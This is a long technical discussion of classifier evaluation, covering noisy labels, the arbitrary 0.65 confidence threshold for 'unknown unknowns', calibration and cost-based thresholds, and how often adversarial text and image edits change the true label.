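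Experts take longer than crowd workers to check labels, but they can find different errors. In the 2021 audit, experts spent 67 seconds on each label, compared with five for crowd workers. At least two experts looked at each image, and they discussed the 23% on which they disagreed until they reached a consensus. On the same flagged photographs, the experts found almost as many wrong labels as the crowd (41.4% compared with 42.2%), but they decided more often that neither the recorded label nor the model's suggestion was right (10.6% compared with 6.4%). In those cases, the model's prediction is still wrong after the label is corrected.

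Careful reviewers can also apply different standards. Guo compared two relabellings of ImageNet and found that they agreed for only 86% of images on whether the original label was right. The share of labels judged wrong was 11.1% in one and 15.7% in the other.

AI reviewers disagree even more about which labels are wrong. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) audited a test set in which people had chosen the better of two AI responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 191 of the choices to be wrong. At least two of three AI models confirmed 118 of these judgments, and all three confirmed 38. According to the paper, the models differ mainly because some are stricter than others about calling a label wrong.

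A label distribution keeps the disagreement and produces fractional errors. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) uses this approach to evaluate classifiers that look for anti-immigrant content on TikTok. If k of N annotators consider an item anti-immigrant, one version of the method estimates the probability that it is as

q = (k + 1) / (N + 2).

If q is the probability that the item is positive, flagging it adds 1 − q to the classifier's expected number of false positives. With two positive votes out of five, q is 3/7, so flagging the item adds about 0.57. Under a majority vote, the item would be labeled negative and flagging it would count as one full false positive.

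The added 1 and 2 keep q away from 0 and 1 when there are few votes. This is sensible for comparing classifiers on disputed items, but it can inflate counts of rare errors. Even if all five annotators agree with the classifier, q is only 6/7, so 1,000 such predictions would add about 143 expected errors.

Label distributions can also be used to test whether a model's confidence matches the split among people. If six out of ten people label an item "positive" and the model gives that label a probability of 0.97, it agrees with the majority, but its confidence is far higher than the level of human agreement. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) points out that such measures evaluate calibration, not the quality of decisions. They can reveal overconfidence even when nobody can show that the label is wrong.

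It is usually better to count disputed items separately from unknown unknowns. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) evaluates models separately on items where annotators agree and items where they don't. HLE-Verified, a checked version of a difficult exam for AI models, divides questions into verified, revised and uncertain groups, according to *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026). In the film-review example, a tester would report five clear errors and 15 disputed predictions, and count only the five errors as unknown unknowns.

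## How high is high confidence?

Under the threshold definition, an error is an unknown unknown only if the model's confidence is at or above τ. Most of the experiments described so far set τ to 0.65. Raising τ reclassifies some unknown unknowns as known unknowns, even though the model's predictions don't change.

### The history of 0.65

The threshold τ = 0.65 comes from Lakkaraju and colleagues, who used it for each dataset without saying why. Their method lets the system's designer choose the threshold, so 0.65 was a setting for their experiments and not part of the definition. They applied it to several types of model, including decision trees and neural networks. A decision tree's score is usually the share of training examples in a branch that had the predicted label, whereas a neural network computes its score with softmax, so 0.65 may not mean the same thing for both.

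Later researchers adopted the 0.65 threshold, but none of them argues for that value. Bansal and Weld use a threshold without stating its value. Maurer and Bennette call the threshold "arbitrary" and note that 0.65 is typical for tasks with two labels. Han and colleagues adopt 0.65 in a footnote that credits all three earlier papers, and Lippmann and colleagues cite only the first.

Researchers need enough errors to compare search methods, and a low threshold leaves more of them to find, though these papers don't give this as a reason for choosing one. Dong, Zhang and Demartini (2020), in *A Region Selection Model to Identify Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*, tried four thresholds on the photographs of cats and dogs. Their method's accuracy in identifying unknown unknowns was 81.2% at a threshold of 0.65, 85.5% at 0.75, 68.5% at 0.85 and 40.2% at 0.95. They conclude that the method does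 better at higher thresholds, but in their figures accuracy rises only up to 0.75. If accuracy here means the share of queries that found an unknown unknown, the later fall is unsurprising, because very confident predictions are less often wrong.

### From two labels to a thousand

With two labels, the predicted label always has a probability of at least 0.5, so a threshold of 0.65 is only 30% of the way from a coin toss to certainty. Few people would call a 65% chance high confidence, and a calibrated model is wrong on 35% of the predictions it makes at that level.

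The same confidence threshold is stricter when there are more labels. The third column of this table shows the confidence that is 30% of the way from the lowest possible value to 1. The last column assumes a confidence of 0.65, with the remaining 0.35 split equally among the other labels, and shows how many times more probable the predicted label is than each of them.

| Labels | Lowest possible confidence | 30% of the way to certainty | Lead over each other label at 0.65 |
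|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 1.9 times |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 3.7 times |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 9.3 times |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.30 | 1,855 times |

If a model is calibrated, its predictions at 0.65 confidence are wrong 35% of the time, whether there are two labels or a thousand. A threshold meant to limit losses can therefore be the same for both tasks, but the threshold needs to differ if "high confidence" means that the model assigns one label a much higher probability than any other.

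Han and colleagues took their confidence threshold of 0.65 from experiments with two labels and used it for a model that started with three labels and ended with six. In the first round, the model made 29 errors on the kinds of object it had been trained on. Their median confidence was 0.649, so the threshold split them roughly in half.

The change from three labels to six also makes it harder to interpret Han and colleagues' finding that retraining lowered the model's confidence in its errors on the new kinds of object. Confidence in correct predictions fell too during the first few rounds, which they attribute to the greater variety of training images. Part of the drop may have come from dividing the probability among more labels while τ stayed at 0.65.

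### Changing the count without changing a prediction

Temperature scaling is a standard way to adjust confidence scores after training. It divides all the raw numbers by the same positive number T, the temperature, before applying softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 moves them further apart. Dividing the raw numbers by the temperature doesn't change which one is largest, so the model predicts the same label at every temperature. Developers usually choose the temperature that gives the true labels the highest overall probability on examples the model has not trained on. For an overconfident model, this temperature is typically above 1.

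With two labels, confidence depends only on the temperature and the margin m, the difference between the two raw numbers:

c = 1 / (1 + exp(−m/T)).

A wrong answer with a margin of 2 has a confidence of 0.88 at T = 1, so it counts as an unknown unknown. At T = 4, its confidence is 0.62 and it no longer counts as one, although the model gives the same answer. The table shows five wrong answers at three temperatures.

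| Margin | Confidence at T = 0.5 | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.9997 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| **Unknown unknowns at τ = 0.65** | **5** | **4** | **2** |

Solving the formula for the margin shows that an error counts if

m ≥ T · ln(τ / (1 − τ)).

For τ = 0.65, the logarithm is 0.62, so the margin has to be at least 0.62 at T = 1 and 2.48 at T = 4. A margin of 2.48 gives a confidence of 0.92 at T = 1, so raising the temperature to 4 has the same effect on the count as raising the threshold to 0.92 at T = 1. At a high enough temperature, every score is close to 0.5, so the model has no unknown unknowns.

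When unknown unknowns are defined by a confidence threshold, a drop in their number is hard to interpret. Lippmann and colleagues retrained BERT, a small language model, on extra texts that a larger model had written to target its confident errors. On film reviews with substituted words, the number of unknown unknowns fell from 1,882 to 1,241. The retrained models were also less confident in their mistakes across the whole range of scores, which the researchers take as a sign of better calibration. Some of the 641 errors that disappeared from the count may therefore be errors that BERT still makes, but with confidence below the 0.65 threshold. The paper's main results can't be used to check this because they give accuracy only for unaltered text.

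Comparing two different models at the same threshold can be even more misleading. *Do System One Decisions Add Up*, a 2026 paper, reports confident errors at a threshold of 0.8 for two models, Jev and Laya. On MASSIVE, a set of requests to voice assistants, Jev made 43 such errors and Laya made 27. Laya made fewer only because it had a confidence of at least 0.8 on 89 requests, while Jev did on 735. Of these confident predictions, 30% of Laya's were wrong, compared with 6% of Jev's. A calibrated model would get at most about 20% wrong at this threshold.

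Calibrating both models on the same kind of data first would make the comparison fairer, because a score of 0.8 would then mean about the same accuracy in each. This works only if new inputs resemble that data. Maurer and Bennette's standardized discovery ratio does not use a threshold.

### What an error costs

The earlier rule for document fields weighs the cost of a check against the cost of an error. If a check costs k and always catches an error, and an unchecked error costs L, the rule simplifies to accepting a prediction when (1 − c)L ≤ k, which gives a threshold of

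τ = 1 − k/L.

If a check costs $5 and an error costs $100, the threshold τ is 0.95. A threshold of 0.65 is right only if a check costs 35% as much as an error, or about $14 per error for a $5 check. If an error costs $100, using 0.65 means accepting a prediction at 0.70 confidence, which saves the $5 check but costs $30 on average in errors. In the courts and hospitals that Lakkaraju and colleagues had in mind, an error can easily cost hundreds of times as much as a check, in which case the threshold should be above 0.99.

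*Answer or Abstain* (Jiang, 2026) traces the idea of letting a classifier decline to answer to papers Chow published in 1957 and 1970. If the penalty is k for declining and L for an error, Chow's rule is to decline whenever the most probable label has a probability below 1 − k/L. With two labels, that probability is never below 0.5, so the classifier should always answer if the penalty for declining is at least half the penalty for an error.

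Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities are correct. If a model assigns a probability of 0.95 to predictions that are right only 85% of the time, accepting one costs $15 on average in the example, three times the price of a check.

### Thresholds written into the question

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose stating a threshold, t, in the instructions of tests for language models. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability c can expect to score

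c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t),

which is above 0 exactly when c is above t. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points at 0.9. At 0.65 it would be only 1.9 points.

The penalty is meant to discourage guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", which is the same as setting t to 0. A model then loses nothing by guessing, however unsure it is. Some exams for people, including India's JEE and NEET, penalize wrong answers, and the American SAT used to.

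Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does, which varies with the application and the users. They argue that grading can still be objective with an arbitrary threshold, as long as the instructions state it. This defence doesn't apply to the 0.65 threshold in research on unknown unknowns. A language model told the threshold can decline to answer, but the classifiers in those experiments had to label every input, and the researchers applied the threshold afterwards.

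Jiang shows that this scoring is Chow's rule in another form. Compared with a correct answer, declining loses 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1/(1 − t) points, so declining loses 1 − t times as much as an error. At t = 0.95, an error loses 20 times as much as declining, the same ratio as in the example with the $5 check and the $100 error.

Jiang's main question is how much a model gains from being allowed to decline when it has to learn from examples both what to answer and when to decline. The analysis covers tasks with two labels and no mislabelled examples. Up to t = 0.5, there is no gain. Above that, declining can reduce the expected loss by a factor of at most 1/(2(1 − t)), or 5 at t = 0.9, and how much of this is achievable depends on the kind of rule the model has to learn:

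- If every number above an unknown cut-off is positive, the model can decline between the highest negative example and the lowest positive one. The gain then grows in proportion to 1/(1 − t).
- If the positive numbers lie in an interval that could be anywhere, a short interval might fit between any two neighbouring negative examples. The model would have to decline almost everywhere to be safe, so with enough data the gain stays below a fixed limit, however high t is.

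A high threshold is therefore most useful when the model can tell where its knowledge ends.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes training a single language model with this scoring to follow whatever threshold the user puts in the prompt. The model decides whether to answer, so nobody needs to compare a score with a threshold. If the model follows the instruction, its wrong answers at a target of t correspond to unknown unknowns at τ = t. Training a model to do this may be difficult. The paper cites an argument that one model can't suit every attitude to risk, because its limited capacity prevents it from optimizing for all penalties at once.

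### Choosing a threshold from the data

A cost-based threshold only works if the confidence score is a probability. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) describes a system that checks scientific claims by breaking each one into conditions and scoring the evidence for and against each condition. Its confidence is the largest difference between the two scores on any critical condition. If the evidence for a critical condition scores 0.8 and the evidence against it scores 0.1, the confidence is at least 0.7, but this doesn't mean the system has at least a 70% chance of being right.

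One alternative is a percentile threshold, which counts a fixed share of the predictions, say the top 20%, as high-confidence. It needs no labels and no costs. With two classes, changing the temperature doesn't affect which predictions it selects, because their order stays the same. With three or more, the order can change. Suppose the raw numbers are 2, 1 and −10 for one photograph and 2, 0.6 and 0.6 for another. At T = 1, the first has the higher confidence (0.73 compared with 0.67), but at T = 0.5, the second does (0.89 compared with 0.88). A percentile threshold also always counts some predictions as high-confidence, even if the model is unsure about everything and its top 20% might start at a confidence of only 0.55.

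A risk-controlled threshold is based on the highest error rate the user will tolerate among accepted predictions. The tester labels a random sample, starts with a strict threshold and lowers it step by step for as long as the data show that the error rate is below the limit. The table below gives an invented example with 500 labelled predictions. Its last column gives the highest error rate compatible with the sample at 95% confidence.

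| Threshold | Predictions accepted | Errors among them | Error rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 120 | 1 | 0.8% | 3.9% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 4 | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| 0.80 | 300 | 12 | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| 0.65 | 420 | 40 | 9.5% | 12.2% |

If the user tolerates a 5% error rate, the tester stops at 0.90. The observed rate at 0.80 is also below 5%, but the sample is too small to rule out a true rate of 6%. Stopping at the first failure matters because a tester who tried many thresholds and picked the most convenient could pass by luck.

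The number of unknown unknowns in this sample depends on how the confidence threshold is set. The fixed threshold of 0.65 gives 40. A percentile threshold that accepts the most confident 60% of predictions gives 12, the risk-controlled threshold gives 4, and the cost-based threshold of 0.95 gives 1.

Conformal prediction, a related method, controls a different error rate. It gives each input a set of possible labels and guarantees that the set contains the true label at a chosen rate, such as 90%. For a 90% rate, it takes a labelled sample, records the probability the model gave to each example's true label, and finds the cut-off that about 90% of these probabilities reach. The set for a new input contains every label whose probability reaches the cut-off. A system could accept a prediction if the set contains one label and send the input to a person if it contains several.

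However, the 90% applies to all inputs together. If 500 of 1,000 inputs get a single label, all 100 permitted misses could be among them, so 20% of the predictions the system accepts could be wrong. A user who cares about confident errors should therefore control the error rate among accepted predictions directly.

Both guarantees also hold only on average and for inputs like those in the labelled sample, so a model can meet them and still misclassify every white dog.

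### Reporting every threshold

Researchers who can't justify a single threshold can report results for many. *Knowing When Not to Answer* points out that varying τ turns one model into a family of classifiers without retraining, from those that answer almost everything to those that rarely answer. A curve of the results shows whether a conclusion depends on the threshold. Suppose that, on the same 500 inputs, a second model made 30 errors above 0.65, compared with 40 for the model in the table, and six above 0.95, compared with one. The second model would look better at the lower threshold and worse at the higher one.

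*Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) includes a curve of this kind, showing how often a classifier wrongly accepts images of classes not on its list at thresholds τ from 0.80 to 0.99. The paper's new method had a lower rate than the plain confidence score at every threshold on all three sets of images, so its advantage does not come from a convenient choice of τ within that range. At 0.99, the new method's rate was 0.30 for birds and 0.03 for aircraft, compared with 0.71 and 1.00 for the plain confidence score.

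A curve plotted against τ still shifts when someone rescales the scores. For tasks with two labels, plotting the error rate against the share of predictions accepted avoids this, because temperature scaling doesn't change how the predictions rank by confidence. In the example, the error rate would be 0.8% with 24% of predictions accepted, 2.0% with 40%, 4.0% with 60% and 9.5% with 84%. The estimate is least certain at the most confident end of the curve, since the 0.8% comes from a single error in 120 predictions and one more error would have doubled it.

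## Has the true label been preserved?

Testers who alter an input usually reuse the original's label, which is cheaper than paying someone to label the new version. This works as long as the alteration hasn't changed the correct answer. The third condition in Lippmann and colleagues' definition excludes alterations that change it.

If altering a text changes its true label and there are only two labels, any prediction that differs from the old label matches the new one. A tester who still scores against the old label will therefore record every correct prediction on that text as an error and every wrong one as correct.

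*TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022) contains 1.5 million successful attacks on text classifiers, in which a program altered a text until the classifier changed its prediction. One of the original texts is a review by someone "dissatisfied with the movie as a whole". One program misspelled "dissatisfied" and two other words, and the classifier switched to "positive" with a confidence of 0.60. Another program replaced "dissatisfied" with "satisfied", and the classifier switched to "positive" with a confidence of 0.84. Only the first switch is clearly an error. A tester who reused the old label and set a confidence threshold of 0.65 would discard the real error and count the correct answer as an unknown unknown, so testers who use a threshold still need to check the label.

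### New labels and extra classes

The third condition is redundant when someone relabels the altered text, as Vandenhof and Law's crowd workers do. With more than two labels, the condition can also exclude real errors. Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, attacked a classifier that sorts questions into six types by the kind of answer they call for. One attack changed a question about how to get free information on electric vehicles so that it began with "When", and the classifier switched from "description" to "number". The new question asks for a date, which this dataset counts as a number, so the classifier was right. Another attack changed "Where does one find Rider College?" to "How does one find Rider College?", and the classifier switched from "location" to "abbreviation". The new question arguably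 asks for a description instead of a location, but it doesn't ask for an abbreviation. If the true label did change, the condition excludes this case, even though the classifier is wrong under both the old label and the new one.

### Why the flagged cases are worse than the average edit

Suppose a program alters 1,000 texts and changes the true label of 100 of them. The model correctly switches its answer on 90 of those 100 and wrongly switches it on 180 of the other 900. A tester who reuses the old labels counts all 270 switches as errors. Of these, 90 are correct answers, so a third of the flagged cases are invalid, even though only a tenth of the alterations changed the true label.

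In general, if a share v of the alterations change the label, and the model switches on a share s₁ of those and a share s₀ of the rest, the invalid share of the flagged cases is

v·s₁ / (v·s₁ + (1 − v)·s₀).

This share is higher than v whenever the model responds more often to changes that alter the true label than to changes that don't, as any useful model does. As with wrong labels in unaltered test sets, the invalid share grows as models improve. If retraining cut the 180 real errors to 45, two thirds of the flagged cases would be invalid.

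Attack programs make changes to the true label more likely because they try many edits per text and keep one that changes the classifier's prediction. Asthana and colleagues allowed up to 500 queries to the classifier for each text. If each candidate edit had a 1% chance of changing the true label, 50 candidates would include at least one such edit about 40% of the time, and that edit is often the one that succeeds.

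*Double Perturbation* (2021) gives a rough estimate of how often synonym swaps preserve the true label. The method rewords a text until swapping one word for a synonym changes the model's prediction. Annotators judged the sentiment of 100 such cases before and after the swap. The swap preserved the sentiment in 85% of the original texts but only 71% of the reworded ones, where it had changed the model's prediction. Some of the drop may come from the rewording, which can make a text hard to read even before the swap.

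A tester should therefore check the flagged cases rather than a random sample of all the altered texts. In the example with 1,000 texts, checking 100 flagged cases would find about 33 changed labels, compared with about 10 from checking 100 texts at random.

### None in a hundred

Lippmann and colleagues inspected 100 randomly chosen altered texts and found none whose true label had changed. They conclude that their alterations are faithful to the originals.

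Finding no cases in a sample doesn't mean there are none. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no cases in n independent checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 100 checks find no cases, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3%.

Even if only 3% of the altered texts changed their true label, the effect could matter. If the program altered all 12,500 film reviews in the test set, 3% would be 375 reviews. Lippmann and colleagues counted 1,882 unknown unknowns on reviews with substituted words, so in the worst case about a fifth of these apparent errors would actually be correct answers. For that to happen, the model would have to switch its answer confidently on all 375. The sample can't rule this out, because it was drawn from the altered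 texts in general, not from the flagged errors.

The limit also applies only to the mixture they sampled, which came from two attack programs on three tasks. TextFooler substitutes words, and DeepWordBug introduces misspellings. If the 100 texts were spread evenly over the six combinations of program and task, each combination got about 17, and the upper limit for any one combination is about 16%.

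### What human raters found elsewhere

Several other groups have asked people to judge altered texts, and most found far more changed labels. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) introduced TextFooler and tested it on film-review sentences and on sentence pairs whose logical relation a model has to identify. Asthana and colleagues had crowd workers rate a sample of their attacks, which came from twelve methods. Roth and colleagues compared their own attack with a rival and with an ordinary paraphrasing program. In *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), Wang, Xu and colleagues used human checks to build a benchmark from attacked texts.

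| Source | Altered texts | Judges | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lippmann and colleagues | 100 at random, three tasks | manual inspection | all labels preserved |
| *Is BERT Really Robust?* | 100 film-review sentences and 100 sentence pairs | people who labelled originals and altered texts in a shuffled mix | 92% and 85% preserved |
| Asthana and colleagues | 5,581 successful attacks | five crowd workers per text | 67.6% preserved |
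| Roth and colleagues | a small sample of financial news | human raters | 59% preserved for their attack, 50% for the rival, 100% for the paraphraser |
| Wang and colleagues | attacks that had passed automatic filters | five trained crowd workers per text | 20–30% dropped for a changed label, 30–40% for too little agreement |

The gap between the first and third rows is too large to be due to chance. If a third of the labels in a population had changed, the probability of drawing 100 texts with no changed labels would be about 1 in 10¹⁷.

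The choice of attack affects how often the true label is preserved, but it explains less than one might expect. Asthana and colleagues' twelve methods include the two that Lippmann and colleagues used, and both groups ran them on IMDB, the same collection of film reviews. On those reviews, Asthana and colleagues found that DeepWordBug preserved 80% of the labels and TextFooler only 41%. This difference makes sense because DeepWordBug misspells words, which readers can still recognize, while TextFooler substitutes other words, and readers can't tell which words were replaced. Each figure comes from about 45 reviews, so either could easily be off by more than 10 percentage points.

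Sampling accounts for some of the rest. Asthana and colleagues rated only attacks that had changed the classifier's prediction, so the selection effect applies here too. But TextFooler succeeded on 51% of the IMDB reviews it attacked and DeepWordBug on 74%. Even if every failed attack preserved the true label, about 30% of all TextFooler attempts and 15% of all DeepWordBug attempts would have changed it by the workers' standard. Under that assumption, a random sample of 100 attempts on film reviews, half from each program, should contain about 22 changed labels.

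Most of the remaining gap probably comes from how the researchers asked the question. The clearest evidence is TextFooler, which scored 92% on film-review sentences in its own paper but 43% on similar short texts in Asthana and colleagues' test, although both looked only at successful attacks. The two groups attacked different classifiers, and a stronger classifier may force the program to make more drastic changes. But they also measured different things. *Is BERT Really Robust?* had people assign one of the task's labels to each text, then compared their labels for the original and altered versions. A review therefore counted as preserved even if people misread it, as long as they misread it the same way before and after the alteration.

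Asthana and colleagues showed workers only the altered text and asked them to rate it from 1 (strongly negative) to 5 (strongly positive). The label of a negative review counted as preserved if the median of the five ratings was below 3. If the ratings were 1, 2, 3, 3 and 4, the median would be 3 and the label would count as lost, even though only one worker rated the text positive. In a task with only two labels, such a text is ambiguous, so a model's prediction of "positive" is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. On IMDB, 52.4% of the labels were preserved. If half of the other reviews had a median of 3, only about 24% of all reviews would have switched from one sentiment to the other.

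On three collections of abusive comments, the workers considered about 81% of the labels preserved, compared with about half on the three sentiment datasets. This is probably because abuse is harder to edit out. One comment calls its target a moron and then insults them in several other ways. One attack replaced "moron" with "cretin" and another replaced it with "moon", and the comment was still abusive both times. A short review may express its opinion in a single word, so replacing that word can reverse the opinion, as when an attack changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic".

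Roth and colleagues warn that preservation rates depend on the instructions, the strictness of the raters, the dataset and the use of crowdsourcing, so rates can be safely compared only within a single study. In their own comparison, the ordinary paraphraser preserved every label in the sample. The version they had trained to attack the classifier fooled it about eight times as often but preserved fewer labels.

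Together, these studies make it likely that word substitutions in film reviews sometimes change the label, although Lippmann and colleagues' sample might suggest that they never do. However, Asthana and colleagues' 41% preservation rate for TextFooler is probably too low, because it counts neutral ratings as changes.

### The 90% in Adversarial GLUE

Wang and colleagues' own breakdown does not support their abstract's claim that around 90% of the attacked texts either change the original meaning or mislead human annotators. The 90% is the share they discarded for any reason. Automatic filters removed 60–80% of the texts before any annotator saw them, dropping those that failed to fool two other models and those with too many altered words.

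If we take the middle of each range, the filters remove 700 of every 1,000 attacked texts. Five annotators then check the remaining 300. About 105 are dropped because fewer than four annotators agree on a label, and about 75 because the annotators agree on a label different from the original. About 120 survive. The annotators therefore find that 180 texts, or 60% of those they check, are ambiguous or have a changed label. Nobody checks the 700 filtered texts, so the total number of such texts could be higher.

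### Same meaning and same label

Some of the most pessimistic figures in this literature measure whether the meaning is preserved, but the third condition requires only that the label stay the same. Changing "The acting is dull" to "The plot is dull" alters the meaning, but both sentences are negative. The label can also change when the meaning doesn't. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a classifier that separates modern from early modern English, for which replacing "why" with "wherefore" changes the correct label.

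Morris and colleagues asked people whether changes to a text had preserved its meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They proposed 4 as the minimum acceptable average. TextFooler averaged 3.28, and an older program, GeneticAttack, averaged 2.70. TextFooler's paper had reported a similarity of 0.91 out of 1 for film reviews, but its raters had only said whether the original and altered sentences were similar. Morris and colleagues think people may call two sentences similar because they differ by a few words, even if those words reverse the meaning.

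They then tightened TextFooler's limits until people agreed that its changes preserved meaning and a grammar checker found no new mistakes. TextFooler's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. The remaining attacks are more convincing. In one, a review advising people to skip the film and buy the soundtrack was classified as positive after "film" was changed to "films". The stricter limits also exclude clumsy or ungrammatical edits that leave a negative review negative, so the drop of more than 60 points doesn't mean that all the lost attacks had changed the label.

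*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) estimates that 96–99% of the attacks it analysed do not preserve meaning. The estimate comes from a probability calculation that combines human judgements of individual word substitutions. In such a calculation, the chance that a text keeps its meaning falls quickly as the number of substitutions grows. If each substitution had a 60% chance of preserving the meaning, independently of the others, a text with eight substitutions would keep its meaning less than 2% of the time. However, the text's true label could easily stay the same even if several substitutions changed its meaning.

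Many attack programs try to preserve meaning by converting the original and altered texts to lists of numbers and rejecting the alteration if the lists differ too much. Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, explain why this often fails for sentiment. The numbers mostly reflect which words occur in the same contexts, and "good" and "bad" occur in nearly identical ones, so a review and its opposite can have almost the same numbers. Based on human ratings, they found that up to 70% of the attacked texts should be discarded because their meaning had changed. They propose a "real" success rate that counts an attack only if raters also accept the altered text as equivalent to the original.

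As a more direct safeguard, Roth and colleagues used a second language model to estimate the probability that each altered text contradicted the original, and they rejected any text with a probability of 20% or more. Human raters still found that 41% of the successful attacks in their sample had changed the label. Financial news has three labels in that dataset, and a sentence can change from neutral to positive without contradicting the original.

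### Language models as judges

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly left the checking to large language models, which can read every altered text instead of a sample. The usual evidence that they are good enough is their agreement with people. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compared a Gemini model with two human annotators on 150 examples, where the task was to decide whether an attacked text was still equivalent to its original. The paper measures agreement with Cohen's kappa,

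κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of cases on which two judges agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Two judges who agree on 85% of cases when chance alone would give 60% have a kappa of about 0.63. The model's kappa was 0.68 with one annotator and 0.64 with the other, while the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.63. So the model agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. This is reassuring about the model but less so about the question, since two careful people often disagree on whether a text is equivalent.

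*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) turns this comparison into a formal procedure that leaves out one human annotator at a time and tests whether the model matches the remaining annotators about as well as the omitted one does. If the model passes for at least half of the annotators, researchers have a statistical justification for replacing the annotators with it.

High average agreement can hide a judge's failure to catch alterations that change the label. If 10% of the alterations change the label, a judge that approves everything is right 90% of the time and catches none of them. Its kappa would be 0, but a judge that missed half of the changes could still have a fairly high kappa. Testing the judge on cases where the correct verdict is known is more informative. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) does this with rewrites that reverse the correct label, where a reliable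 judge should change its verdict, and rewrites that change only the layout or wording, where the verdict should stay the same.

*Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) planted errors in texts that two language-model judges had already accepted, 50 for each type of error in each setting. The errors reversed an opinion, changed a person's occupation or garbled the text. At most 10% of the changed occupations and garbled texts passed both judges. With 50 cases, an observed rate of 10% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 20%. The reversed opinions that passed were mostly in mixed reviews, where the planted phrase changed the verdict on one aspect, such as the food, but not the overall opinion. Whether accepting these reviews was a mistake depends on the task, since the label was preserved if the task is to classify overall sentiment.

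Some researchers still assume that labels are preserved without checking each item. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) tests language models on texts with altered spelling and punctuation. Its rules never add, remove or reorder words, so it keeps the original labels, though it acknowledges that they were not verified for every text. Assuming preservation is more defensible here than it would be for word substitutions, but it isn't completely safe. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) gives the example of a program that changed "capital" to "apitpul" in a question about Chile. If a model no longer gives the original answer to that question, it has not really made a mistake.

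Cho and colleagues used metamorphic testing, which relies only on label preservation to detect errors. If two texts have the same correct label and a model gives them different ones, at least one answer is wrong, and the tester doesn't need to know which. They ran about 560,000 such tests on three language models. In some tests the answer should have stayed the same, and in others it should have changed, for example after the program added a negation. They read 967 of the apparent failures and found that only 62% were real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was an alteration that changed the text too much or too little. Using a language model for the more complicated alterations did not eliminate the false alarms.

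Rerunning the test doesn't expose these false alarms. Cho and colleagues ran each failed test ten times in total. Failures caused by faulty alterations recurred in all ten runs 46% of the time, compared with 21% for real faults. They attribute this to the defect being in the text rather than the model, so it is present on every run. Keeping only the most repeatable failures would therefore increase the share of invalid ones.

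### Images

Researchers usually limit how much an image can be changed and assume that a small enough change can't affect the true label. For the small images in CIFAR-10, a common limit is 8 steps per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 3%.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found that this limit is too loose. They trained a classifier to withstand such changes and attacked it with AutoAttack, a standard test program. It still labeled 74% of the 10,000 attacked test images correctly, the best result at the time. They then had people look at the 2,629 images it got wrong and judged 727 of them, or 28%, to be invalid because the original label no longer fitted, as with a horse that people could no longer recognize.

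They estimate that only about 10% of all attacked images are invalid, so this is a real case of the selection effect. If about 1,000 of the 10,000 images were invalid, the classifier failed to give the old label on roughly 73% of those and on 21% of the others. These rates are close to those in the invented example with 1,000 texts. With ten classes, though, the classifier didn't necessarily get the invalid images right, because an image may have come to resemble a third class, or nothing in particular.

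Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would agree with the original labels on about 90% of the attacked images, and they predict that classifiers' accuracy will level off near the same figure however much computing power goes into training. To score 98%, a classifier would have to give the original label to many images for which people think that label is wrong.

Their attack targeted a classifier that had learned to ignore small meaningless changes, which probably made the problem worse. An attack on an ordinary classifier can succeed with a pattern that people barely notice, but an attack on a robust one more often has to alter features that people also rely on. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which images made to fool robust networks were also better at fooling people.

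Small changes can also alter the true label without affecting the model's answer. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) produced such images for some of the most robust classifiers then available. Some of these classifiers came with a mathematical proof that no change of that size could alter the prediction. The proofs were correct, so the classifiers kept giving the old answer even when human labellers said that the class had changed.

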